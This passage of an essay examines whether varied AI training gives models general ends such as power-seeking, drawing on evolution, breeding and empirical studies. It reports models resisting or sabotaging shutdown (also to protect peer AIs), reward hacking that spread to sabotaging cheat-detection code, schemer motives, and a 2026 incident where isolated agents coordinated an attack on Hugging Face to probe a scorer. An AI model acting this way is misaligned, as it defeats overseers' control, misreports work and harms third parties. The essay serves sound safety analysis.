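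That goes too far on the question of general ends, because the cause is at least partly present in training. Selection and training both favour whatever led to success in varied conditions, and nobody yet understands either process well enough to dismiss the similarity. But Pope is right that the four differences make evolution a weak guide to the details.

#### What lifetimes suggest about general ends

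The lifetime comparison doesn't clearly favour either hypothesis. Children begin with much the same drives and grow up to care about particular people, places and pursuits, as the skills-only hypothesis would predict. Yet some people who first wanted money for what it buys seem to end up wanting it for itself. If that is common, learning can turn a general means into an end even though evolution didn't build in a desire for it. A lifetime also resembles training in the way that matters most for concepts, because experience can lead people to value anything they can think about, including influence.

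There are also billions of human lives to study, whereas the human species evolved only once. These lives are not fully independent, since everyone starts with similar drives. This suggests that AI systems from different companies might share goals to the extent that the companies reward the same things, such as users' approval. If so, what the companies reward matters more than anything about human ancestors.

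Someone who deliberately designed a child's drives would probably still be surprised by what the adult pursued. For example, a designer might give people curiosity so that they explore their surroundings, and later find them exploring video game worlds instead. Comparing AI training to deliberate design rather than natural selection therefore doesn't remove the problem of unexpected goals.

#### Objections to the comparison

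The comparison assumes that people learn most of what matters during their lives. Replying to CuriousApe11's *Natural Selection vs Gradient Descent* (2023), Byrnes basically agrees that evolution mostly designs a learning algorithm, but notes that Pinker, Cosmides and Tooby belong to a school that gives learning a smaller role. If they are right, natural selection produced much of what Byrnes attributes to learning in childhood.

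Zador gives another reason for doubt, which is that a new network usually starts with random weights, while a newborn animal starts with a highly structured brain. Training therefore has to supply both what an animal inherits and what it learns. One system for answering questions about pictures needed more than ten million labelled examples. To get that many in a year, a child would have to ask a question every three seconds, day and night. Zador suggests that "supervised evolution" would be about as accurate a name for such training as "supervised learning".

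#### Selective breeding

The 2026 critique of Yudkowsky and Soares's book also compares AI training to selective breeding. Nobody chooses what a child's brain finds rewarding, and some of the results are unfortunate. People can enjoy humiliating each other, for example. Breeders do choose which animals reproduce, much as engineers choose what to reward when training an AI. Dogs have lived with humans for thousands of years, and they have smaller adrenal glands and lower levels of stress hormones than wolves. Many breeds rarely attack people unprovoked, and the dangerous breeds are mostly those bred for aggression.

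The critic thinks gradient descent should do better than breeding because it adjusts individual weights and can use abstract concepts, which makes it more like learning in a brain. Training would then combine a breeder's choice of goals with a brain's precision, both of which ordinary natural selection lacks.

The dog example gives some reason to think that a process can produce the ends people select for. It is weaker evidence about what those ends would lead to in a much more capable mind. The critic imagines extremely intelligent dogs that replace their owners with better ones who have more time to play.

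### What the two processes still have in common

Yudkowsky and Soares accept most of these differences. They say the most important known difference is that gradient descent can learn through a wider channel, and they warn against most analogies between AI and biology. But they say that both processes "blindly adjust inner parameters to produce a required outward behavior", and their argument depends on this similarity. A gradient shows how each weight affects the network's output, but not whether the weights make up a desire, a calculation or a long list of habits.

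So good behaviour in training still doesn't prove that a network has good goals, but this doesn't show that its goals will be general. To show that, we would need to know which of the many high-scoring networks gradient descent is likely to find, and its differences from natural selection matter a great deal here. *Matching Accuracy, Different Geometry* (2026) reports that evolution strategies and GRPO, a widely used form of reinforcement learning, can find different networks even when their scores are equal.

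Yudkowsky and Soares also use the differences to support their pessimism. Most evolved species lack human kindness, and male lions routinely kill other males' cubs. They argue that if evolution seldom produces such kindness, a very different process is even less likely to. The same reasoning should lower confidence that AI will share any other human end, including the desire for power.

Yudkowsky and Soares suspect that the models gradient descent had produced by 2024 were mostly enormous collections of fairly shallow patterns, with some deeper structure. Llama 3.1 405B, for example, has 126 layers, each performing about four operations in sequence, so it produces each piece of a word in at most about 500 consecutive steps. Such a model might have many habits that resemble the pursuit of resources but no single desire for them. Yudkowsky and Soares call this a wild guess, however, and say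 that the models of 2025 already seemed less shallow. A model that writes out its reasoning can also take many more steps, because it reads what it has written before continuing.

### Learning within a context window

The argument that training lacks evolution's two levels has an important weakness, because a language model can learn without any change to its weights. It can learn from its *context window*, the text it can take into account at one time, including the user's instructions and whatever it has written so far. If someone explains the rules of an invented game, the model may be able to play it for the rest of the conversation. Its weights stay the same, so it forgets the game when the conversation ends.

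This resembles Pope's account of animals. Gradient descent is the outer process and in-context learning is the inner one. What the model learns in context is lost when the session ends, unless someone saves it. Notes passed from one session to the next would be a little like culture. Byrnes acknowledges that GPT-3, a language model from 2020, could be called a learning algorithm discovered by automated search, since its later layers use the results of computations in its earlier layers. He doesn't consider this a serious exception because he doubts that this kind of learning is enough by itself for human-level intelligence. A person can resolve a contradiction between two beliefs and build on the result for years.

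This form of two-level optimization still differs a lot from the evolution of animals. The weights can store far more information than a genome, and they can pass on detailed skills as well as inclinations. The inner learner also gets far fewer than 1.2 billion updates before the outer process takes its next step. RL², which trains a network with a memory over whole simulated lives, has the same two-level structure, and its agents explored well without inheriting a separate reward for exploring.

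A context window might favour general goals most if every task depended on facts that the weights couldn't contain, such as where an unfamiliar company keeps its files. A model that looked around first would do better at all such tasks, as a curious animal does in a new place. Training could instil this as a habit that serves the task or as something the model values for its own sake. Researchers could test which by giving the model everything it needs at the start and checking whether it still looks around when doing so makes its work worse.

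## Which ends varied AI training rewards and what trained models show

In the economic models, selection makes something an end if it affects fitness in the same way for many generations and an individual would struggle to learn about it in one lifetime. This rule doesn't depend on genes, so it can also suggest which ends an AI might acquire, as long as we know what stays the same across training tasks.

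### What stays the same from task to task

Suppose a company trains a language model to work as an agent. For each task, the company gives the model a written instruction, tools such as a web browser, and a limited number of steps. A *grader*, which may be a program, a person or another model, then scores the result. Training makes the actions in high-scoring attempts more likely. One task might be to fix a payroll program and the next to answer a legal question, but both have an instruction, tools, a step limit and a grader.

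Our ancestors' lives had quite different things in common.

| Constant across ancestral lives | Human drive | Nearest constant across training tasks | End the rule would predict in AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| A body that runs out of energy | Hunger | None, since the developer supplies the power | None |
| Relatives who carry the same genes | Care for kin | Other copies of the model | None, unless developers score copies as a team |
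| Rivals for rank | Desire for status | A grader | Producing work that graders like |
| Injury and death | Pain and fear | A limit on the episode | Finishing in time |
| Unfamiliar surroundings | Curiosity | Unfamiliar files and tools | Looking around first |
| No equivalent | None | An instruction | Doing what the instruction asks |

An animal that dies young loses every child it might have had. But a training episode ends whatever the model does, and its ending doesn't lower the score for work the model has already handed in. An interruption halfway through usually does lower the score, because the work is unfinished. So if the rule holds, a model will care about interruptions only until it finishes its work.

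Evolution can favour helping relatives because their children carry some of the helper's genes, and Hamilton's rule predicts more help between closer relatives, other things equal. Copies of one model have identical weights, which makes them at least as similar as identical twins, but most reinforcement learning does not reward one copy for another's success. It makes the actions in an attempt more likely only if that same attempt scores well. If one copy helps another and fails its own task as a result, training makes the helping less likely, even though the other copy benefited.

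The grader is the best candidate for something a model would come to care about. A model usually can't see its score while it is working, so it can't learn by trial and error what a particular grader rewards. But graders have a lot in common, and most reward programs that pass their tests and explanations that sound confident. In the economic models, these conditions favour a built-in liking.

The rule therefore predicts two ends: doing what the instruction asks and scoring well. Both lead to the same behavior as long as graders are accurate. If a grader has a flaw, only a model whose end is scoring well will exploit it. Both ends apply to every task, and different companies use similar instructions and graders, so models from different companies could share either one. Neither is on Bostrom's list of convergent instrumental goals.

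Resources and influence are weaker candidates by this comparison. Whatever a model acquires during a task usually disappears when the episode ends, so training does little to make it want more than the task requires. That could change if developers trained agents on months-long projects, with budgets and memories that carried over between tasks.

*An Aristotelian Ontology of Instrumental Goals* (Fourie, 2025) draws a related contrast from Aristotle. An oak feeds itself and produces more oaks because of what it is, whereas a bed is for sleeping on because people made it and use it for that. Fourie groups AI systems with the bed because their ends come from design, training and use. They can still do harm, since any end that a system pursues for long enough will require certain means. Fourie therefore thinks people will have to manage instrumental goals rather than hope to eliminate them.

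### Does selfishness require unguided selection?

Training selects AI systems, and so do companies when they choose which models to sell, copy and build on. The AI researcher Dan Hendrycks argued in 2023 that this competition is a form of natural selection and will tend to produce selfish AI. He relied on three conditions from the biologist Richard Lewontin, all of which AI systems meet: individuals differ, some kinds leave more copies than others, and offspring resemble their parents. Natural selection usually produces creatures that protect themselves and compete for dominance, so Hendrycks expects it to do the same with AI.

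*The Selfish Machine?*, by Boudry and Friederich, points out that dogs also meet Lewontin's conditions. Breeders killed aggressive dogs or kept them from mating, and many breeds became docile. Selection favours selfishness when nobody guides it, but people can guide it to favour the traits they want. Boudry and Friederich call a population domesticated if people control its reproduction. By this standard today's AI systems are domesticated, since GPT-4 didn't produce GPT-5 by competing with other models in the wild. They add that a domesticated system can still be dangerous, for example if an army selected AI for lethality, much as breeders have selected dogs for fighting.

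Hendrycks could reply that competition between companies will override anyone's good intentions. Boudry and Friederich answer that competition has made some risky technologies safer. Airlines compete partly on safety, and nuclear power now causes few deaths for the energy it produces. Boudry and Friederich accept that AI is harder to regulate, because it has so many uses and engineers understand so little of what happens inside it. But traditional breeders knew nothing about DNA and sometimes got nasty surprises, such as poisonous potatoes, and their choices still were not blind in the way that favours selfishness.

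This is a good answer to the claim that market competition alone will give AI the instincts of a wild animal. It is less reassuring about what guided selection will produce, since a breeder can see that a dog doesn't bite but not why. Boudry and Friederich consider an AI that hides its selfishness from the people selecting it, and object that such an AI would have to be selfish already. Their objection works against an account in which selfishness builds up gradually over many generations of models, but not if a single training run can produce an unwanted motive for some other reason. They don't discuss that possibility in detail, and they leave instrumental convergence outside the scope of their argument.

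They agree with Hendrycks about one case, in which AI systems have "gone feral" and begun to copy themselves without supervision and compete for money and computing power. Blind selection could then take over. Such systems would also face most of the conditions in the table's left-hand column. They could run out of power, meet rivals or be deleted, and a lineage that didn't care about these things would probably die out.

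### Different motives behind the same behaviour

Alex Mallen and Buck Shlegeris, who work at the AI safety group Redwood Research, proposed a way to think about the motives that training can't see. They published it in December 2025 as *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations*. In their model, a network contains *cognitive patterns* that can drive its behaviour, and training keeps the patterns whose actions lead to their being kept. A follow-up, *Clarifying the role of the behavioral selection model*, describes three kinds of pattern that could do very well:

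- A *fitness-seeker* wants to be selected, or wants something closely tied to selection, such as reward, for its own sake.
- A *schemer* has some other long-term goal, and tries to do well in training because this will give it influence later.
- A *kludge* is a collection of narrower wants that add up to high scores on the training tasks, such as wanting the tests to pass and wanting to tell users what they like to hear.

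If all three kinds of model understand how training works and do whatever earns the most reward, they behave identically during training, including by cheating whenever that helps. Their behavior differs later, when they have other options. A schemer might try to disable the systems that monitor it. A kludge would be unlikely to pursue such a plan competently, because its drives fit the situations it was trained in.

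Humans are kludges in this sense, because their drives for sweetness, warmth and respect together worked well in ancestral conditions. Someone who wanted only descendants would be a fitness-seeker. Evolution had trouble producing such a person, partly because people couldn't observe their own fitness. A language model may be in a better position, since it can read about how developers train models and often work out how a grader is likely to judge its work.

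Of the three patterns, kludges fit the skills-only hypothesis best, because their ends remain specific to what training rewarded. Fitness-seekers fit the shared-ends hypothesis, because even those trained on different tasks would have an end in common. Schemers might all seek power, but only as a means to final goals that could be completely different.

A simple calculation shows when training can tell two motives apart. Let one motive earn *d* more points per task than another on average, and let *N* measure how much training takes place. In a simple model of selection,

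odds after training = odds before training × e^(*Nd*)

Suppose the odds that a network wants a high score, rather than to do the task as intended, start at 1 to 99. The two motives earn the same reward on 95% of tasks. On the other 5%, the grader has a flaw, and a network that wants a high score earns one point while one that does the task as intended earns nothing. Then *d* is 0.05, and if *N* is 100, the odds are multiplied by e⁵, or about 148, which raises the chance that the network wants a high score from 1% to 60%. If the developers fix every flaw, *d* is zero and the odds stay at 1 to 99. But odds that started at 99 to 1 would also stay the same, because a network that wants a high score does the task as intended when nothing else scores higher.

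The starting odds matter a great deal, and nobody knows what they are. The follow-up lists other factors that the model leaves out. An AI might change its motives by reflecting on them, and this could matter more than selection. Culture explains much of what people want today, and something similar could happen among AI systems that communicate and remember. Redwood Research's *Risk from fitness-seeking AIs* warns that selfish, unambitious motives could become coordinated and long-term while a system is in use.

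An unintended want isn't necessarily dangerous. Redwood Research's *The case for satiating cheaply-satisfied AI preferences* makes a comparison with hunger, which selection made very strong but most people can now satisfy easily. Someone with enough to eat has no reason to steal bread. Likewise, an AI that wants high scores might cause little trouble if developers let it get them without escaping human control.

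Experiments can compare how well different motives predict what an AI does when its situation changes, which is how Bostrom's tax example separates a means from an end. They can do this even if, as *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* (2025) argues, goal-directedness can't be measured objectively.

### Agents trained on millions of tasks

A 2021 DeepMind experiment came close to training an agent on varied tasks and then examining its goals. The agents trained in XLand, a simulated world of ramps, cubes and spheres that up to three players could share. Each game came with a goal, such as being near the purple cube or seeing an opponent without being seen. According to *Generally capable agents emerge from open-ended play* (2021), each agent in the final generation played about 700,000 different games in 4,000 different worlds, for a total of 3.4 million distinct tasks.

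Each agent could observe its goal but not its reward, which the training process used only to adjust the agent's weights. The agents still learned to recognize success. In *Open-Ended Learning Leads to Generally Capable Agents*, Stooke, Mahajan and colleagues (2021) found that a network's internal activity showed whether it was currently earning reward.

The agents' skills became general. They could play hide and seek and capture the flag, which were not among their training games. When they didn't know what to do, they experimented. In one puzzle, an agent had to put a purple cube near both a black cube and a yellow cube while keeping the black and yellow cubes apart. It moved the cubes around for most of a minute, looked at the result, and stopped once the arrangement was right. Whatever their own goal was, agents also went looking for other players to see what they were doing.

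This resembles curiosity, but it seems to have served the goal, since the agent stopped experimenting when it succeeded. To test how attached the agents were to their goals, Stooke and colleagues took 500 simple tasks and changed the goal partway through the episode, which had never happened in training. The agents scored almost exactly as well as agents whose memory the researchers had wiped when the new goal arrived. Bostrom's list includes keeping one's final goals unchanged, and these agents showed no sign of trying to do so.

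One result suggests otherwise. In a game where each of two players had to move one of two spheres, an agent could avoid a conflict by choosing the sphere the other player didn't want. Agents with more training did this more often, although it didn't necessarily earn them more reward there. They may have kept a preference for avoiding conflict even where it was no longer useful, as they would keep a shared end. But both spheres were equally far away, so an agent gave up nothing by avoiding the conflict.

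The most telling failure came when Stooke and colleagues put an object on the far side of a chasm, where an agent could reach it only by building a ramp. The agents walked into the chasm and stayed there for the rest of the episode. They had been able to escape from every place in their training worlds, and they behaved as if they could never be trapped. Animals whose ancestors lived among cliffs tend to be more careful. The rule about constants would predict both behaviors, because a fear of falling is useful only where falls do lasting harm.

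The XLand results favour the skills-only hypothesis, but the training design made that outcome likely. The agents received a new goal with every game, so a fixed goal of their own would often have conflicted with the one they were given. DeepMind warned that it was hard to attribute intentions to the agents, because much of what they did looked accidental.

### Resistance to shutdown

Palisade Research, a nonprofit that studies dangerous AI behaviour, ran the best-known tests of whether language models protect themselves. A model worked through a series of maths problems and learned partway through that asking for the next one would shut down its machine. *Incomplete Tasks Induce Shutdown Resistance in Some Frontier LLMs* (Schlatter, Weinstein-Raun and Ladish, 2026) reports more than 100,000 trials with thirteen models. Several models sometimes interfered with the shutdown to finish the problems.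 Some did so in up to 97% of trials, despite explicit instructions not to.

Models that value survival as an end should resist shutdown whether or not they have work to finish, while models that value it only as a means of finishing their work should stop resisting once the work is done. Google DeepMind's *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity?* describes a 2025 experiment that tested this with Gemini 2.5 Pro, using 1,000 trials for each version.

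| Version | Gemini 2.5 Pro complied immediately |
|---|---|
| No advance warning about shutdown | 7% |
| Advance warning that a shutdown may come and that the model must allow it | 84% |
| Clear statement that shutdown takes priority over all other instructions | 100% |
| The same statement, plus news that a newer model will replace this one | 100% |
| Shutdown requested only after the model has handed in its answers | 100% |

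Google DeepMind counted anything other than immediate compliance as a failure, including Gemini's attempts to submit its answers early or save its results, so the 7% is less alarming than it looks. Whenever Gemini failed to comply after the advance warning, it wrote in its reasoning about finishing its task or not losing its progress. It also often suspected that the shutdown message was part of the puzzle. Two OpenAI models, o3 and o4-mini, complied in all 500 trials of each of the last three versions.

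These results match the prediction that models will care about interruptions before they finish a task but not afterwards. With no failures in 1,000 trials, the true failure rate in that setting is probably below 0.3%. A person who valued life for its own sake would probably be no more willing to die after finishing a task than before. Google DeepMind concludes more cautiously that the experiment leaves room for a mild preference for survival, but that models are too sensitive to wording for this setting to measure one.

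*Shutdown resistance in reasoning models*, an earlier Palisade report, describes a series of increasingly firm instructions that reduced resistance but often did not eliminate it. Grok 4's resistance instead rose from 93% to 97%, according to Live Science's *AI models refuse to shut themselves down when prompted*. Google DeepMind tested Palisade's clearer wording in its own version of the experiment and found it less effective than Google DeepMind's wording. Schlatter and colleagues also found that, contrary to their expectations, models were less likely to obey the instruction when it came from the developer's settings than when it came in the user's message. Neither a survival drive nor a sensible reading of unclear orders explains this well.

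Readers of Google DeepMind's post disagreed about what it implied. One argued that "ambiguity" was the wrong diagnosis, because the models had worked out that a shutdown would stop them from reaching their goal. He thought this was exactly how convergent instrumental goals arise, and that an explicit order had merely outweighed the reasoning. Developers can't write such an order for every harmful means to an end. Another reader thought the results showed only narrow reasoning about the task at hand, and gave no evidence that training had produced a general tendency towards self-preservation.

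Both commenters could be right. An AI that resists shutdown only to finish its work may still be dangerous if the work is important or never ends. But survival is not one of its final goals, so the experiment supports the skills-only hypothesis on this point, at least for models from 2025.

Unfinished work doesn't explain a newer result as easily. Fortune's *AI models will secretly scheme to protect other AI models* (2026) describes experiments in which researchers at Berkeley and Santa Cruz tested whether models would protect another AI from shutdown. Gemini 3 Flash disabled the shutdown mechanism in 99.7% of trials when its earlier interactions with the other AI had been positive. A Google DeepMind team had found that sabotage for self-preservation almost vanished when prompts didn't stress the importance of the model's goal. But Song, one of the researchers on the newer study, told Fortune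 that her team's prompts contained no such language.

If models do care about each other's survival, they may have learned it from the many stories people have written about loyalty to friends. The comparison of training tasks doesn't explain it, because ordinary training doesn't reward a model for what happens to its peers.

### Wanting to score well

The rule about constants predicts more strongly that models will care about graders than that they will care about survival. Plenty of evidence shows that models exploit flaws in their graders, which researchers call *reward hacking*. But a model might do this because it wants high scores in general, or because it has a habit of making tests pass.

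In *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (2025), MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic gave a model information about ways to cheat on programming tasks, then trained it with reinforcement learning on real tasks where cheating worked. When the model learned to cheat, it also began to misbehave in ways that training had never rewarded. When asked to work on code for detecting such cheating, it tried to sabotage the code 12% of the time.

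Here a narrow reward had broad effects, which went beyond a stronger desire for high scores, since sabotage of this kind earned the model nothing in training. MacDiarmid and colleagues also told the model during training that cheating was acceptable on these tasks. It cheated just as much, but the other misbehaviour fell by 75 to 90%. The reward was the same in both cases, so the difference apparently came from what cheating meant in context. A model that cheats against its instructions may come to act like an untrustworthy character in general, but cheating with permission isn't a sign of untrustworthiness.

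*Evaluating the Paperclip Maximizer* (He et al., 2025) tested for instrumental goals more directly, by giving language models tasks such as making money and checking whether their answers involved things like self-replication or avoiding shutdown. Models trained to reason through reinforcement learning showed such signs about twice as often as those trained mainly on human ratings. That fits the idea that training on tasks makes models more likely to pursue useful means. However, the models differed in many other ways, including capability, and a better planner will think of more means to an end. The comparison also can't show whether any model wanted these means for their own sake.

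#### The July 2026 incident

An incident in July 2026 provides evidence from a much less controlled situation. OpenAI was testing agents on cybersecurity tasks, some of which were accidentally impossible. Agents that should have been isolated found a way to communicate, and about 700 of them attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. METR, which evaluates AI systems, analysed about 1,300 transcripts and more than 70,000 messages and files for its *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). It had to leave much of the reading to other AI agents, which it describes as often unreliable.

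METR concluded that the agents attacked mainly to find out how the scorer worked. Finding correct answers seems to have been a lesser aim, since many agents were already convinced that their task had no solution. The agents expected the scorer to check how they had reached their answers, and put enormous effort into getting past this check, which OpenAI had not actually implemented.

An agent that only wanted to do its task as intended would have reported that the task was impossible. These agents behaved more like fitness-seekers, or like kludges that included a strong desire to pass. Any access they gained seems to have been a means to a better score, so the incident is only weak evidence that they wanted power as an end, even though it looked like a power grab.

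The agents worried a lot about how a scorer would judge the record of their actions, but seemed to assume it would not look at their written reasoning. This may be a small example of how a condition that stays the same throughout training affects what a system cares about. OpenAI tries not to train its models on that reasoning. METR suggests that the agents may have learned from training that scorers ignore it, though they could also have learned this by reading about the test.

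Some agents ran experiments that could ruin their own chances but would give the group useful information, which the desire for a high score doesn't fully explain. Many had little to lose, because they had nearly run out of time or thought the scorer would reject them anyway. This explains why they were willing to fail, but not why they helped. METR found that agents joined in partly because they thought the group's research would be useful and partly because they were inclined to help their "peers". Of the 533 agents that had been active in the group for at least four hours before the attack, over 90% soon took part.

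Reinforcement learning that scores each attempt separately should not produce much generosity of this kind. It might have if cooperating raised the helpers' own scores. OpenAI has said that agents were already communicating without permission during training in May, but METR did not investigate how the generosity arose in training, so it can't say whether this mattered.

### Motives copied from human text

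Language models first learn to predict an enormous amount of human writing. It is full of people who want to live, help their friends and get good marks, and it includes many stories about robots that refuse to be switched off. A model may therefore act as if it wanted to survive because it is continuing a familiar kind of story, and varied training on tasks might not have contributed to this behavior at all.

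Anthropic's *Persona selection model* develops this idea. In this theory, a language model learns from text to simulate many characters, including an AI assistant. Later training refines the assistant character, whose traits largely determine how the assistant behaves. The theory fits the result about permitted cheating well, because the same action can be evidence of a bad character or of a good one following the rules. It could also explain the loyalty between models and the agents' readiness to help each other.

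Anthropic is less sure that the theory is complete. Later training might also give a model goals that don't belong to any character, and longer and more intensive training might make models less like human characters. The scale of this training already grew substantially during 2025.

XLand and the grid worlds in which researchers evolved or learned reward functions avoid this problem, because their agents began from scratch and learned nothing from human writing. These experiments show that optimization alone can produce general habits of exploration, and sometimes a built-in reward for exploring. But XLand's agents were far less capable than a modern language model, and they had no way to seek power, whatever their goals.

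In their study of reward hacking, MacDiarmid et al. compared the same model before and after it learned to cheat, so training must have caused the change. But the model's new behavior could still have come from text it had learned from. The comparison in He et al. is weaker because it used different models that had learned from different text.

Resistance in the shutdown tests is poor evidence that training on tasks created a survival drive, because models also learn from human writing about the fear of death, which should push them towards self-preservation. Ready compliance is more informative because the models complied despite that influence. However, developers train models to follow instructions, which may have hidden a preference against being shut down.

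The agents' interest in the scorer is somewhere in between. People cheat in exams and write about it, so a model could have learned this interest from text too. But few people care intensely about the record of their actions while ignoring a written account of their plans, so that combination looks more like a product of training. Even here, the end is probably a high score, which is useful for little except being selected.

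None of these studies of language models changed how varied the training tasks were while keeping the text the same. If variety itself creates general ends, a model trained on a thousand kinds of task should show more of these ends than a copy trained for the same length of time on only ten kinds.
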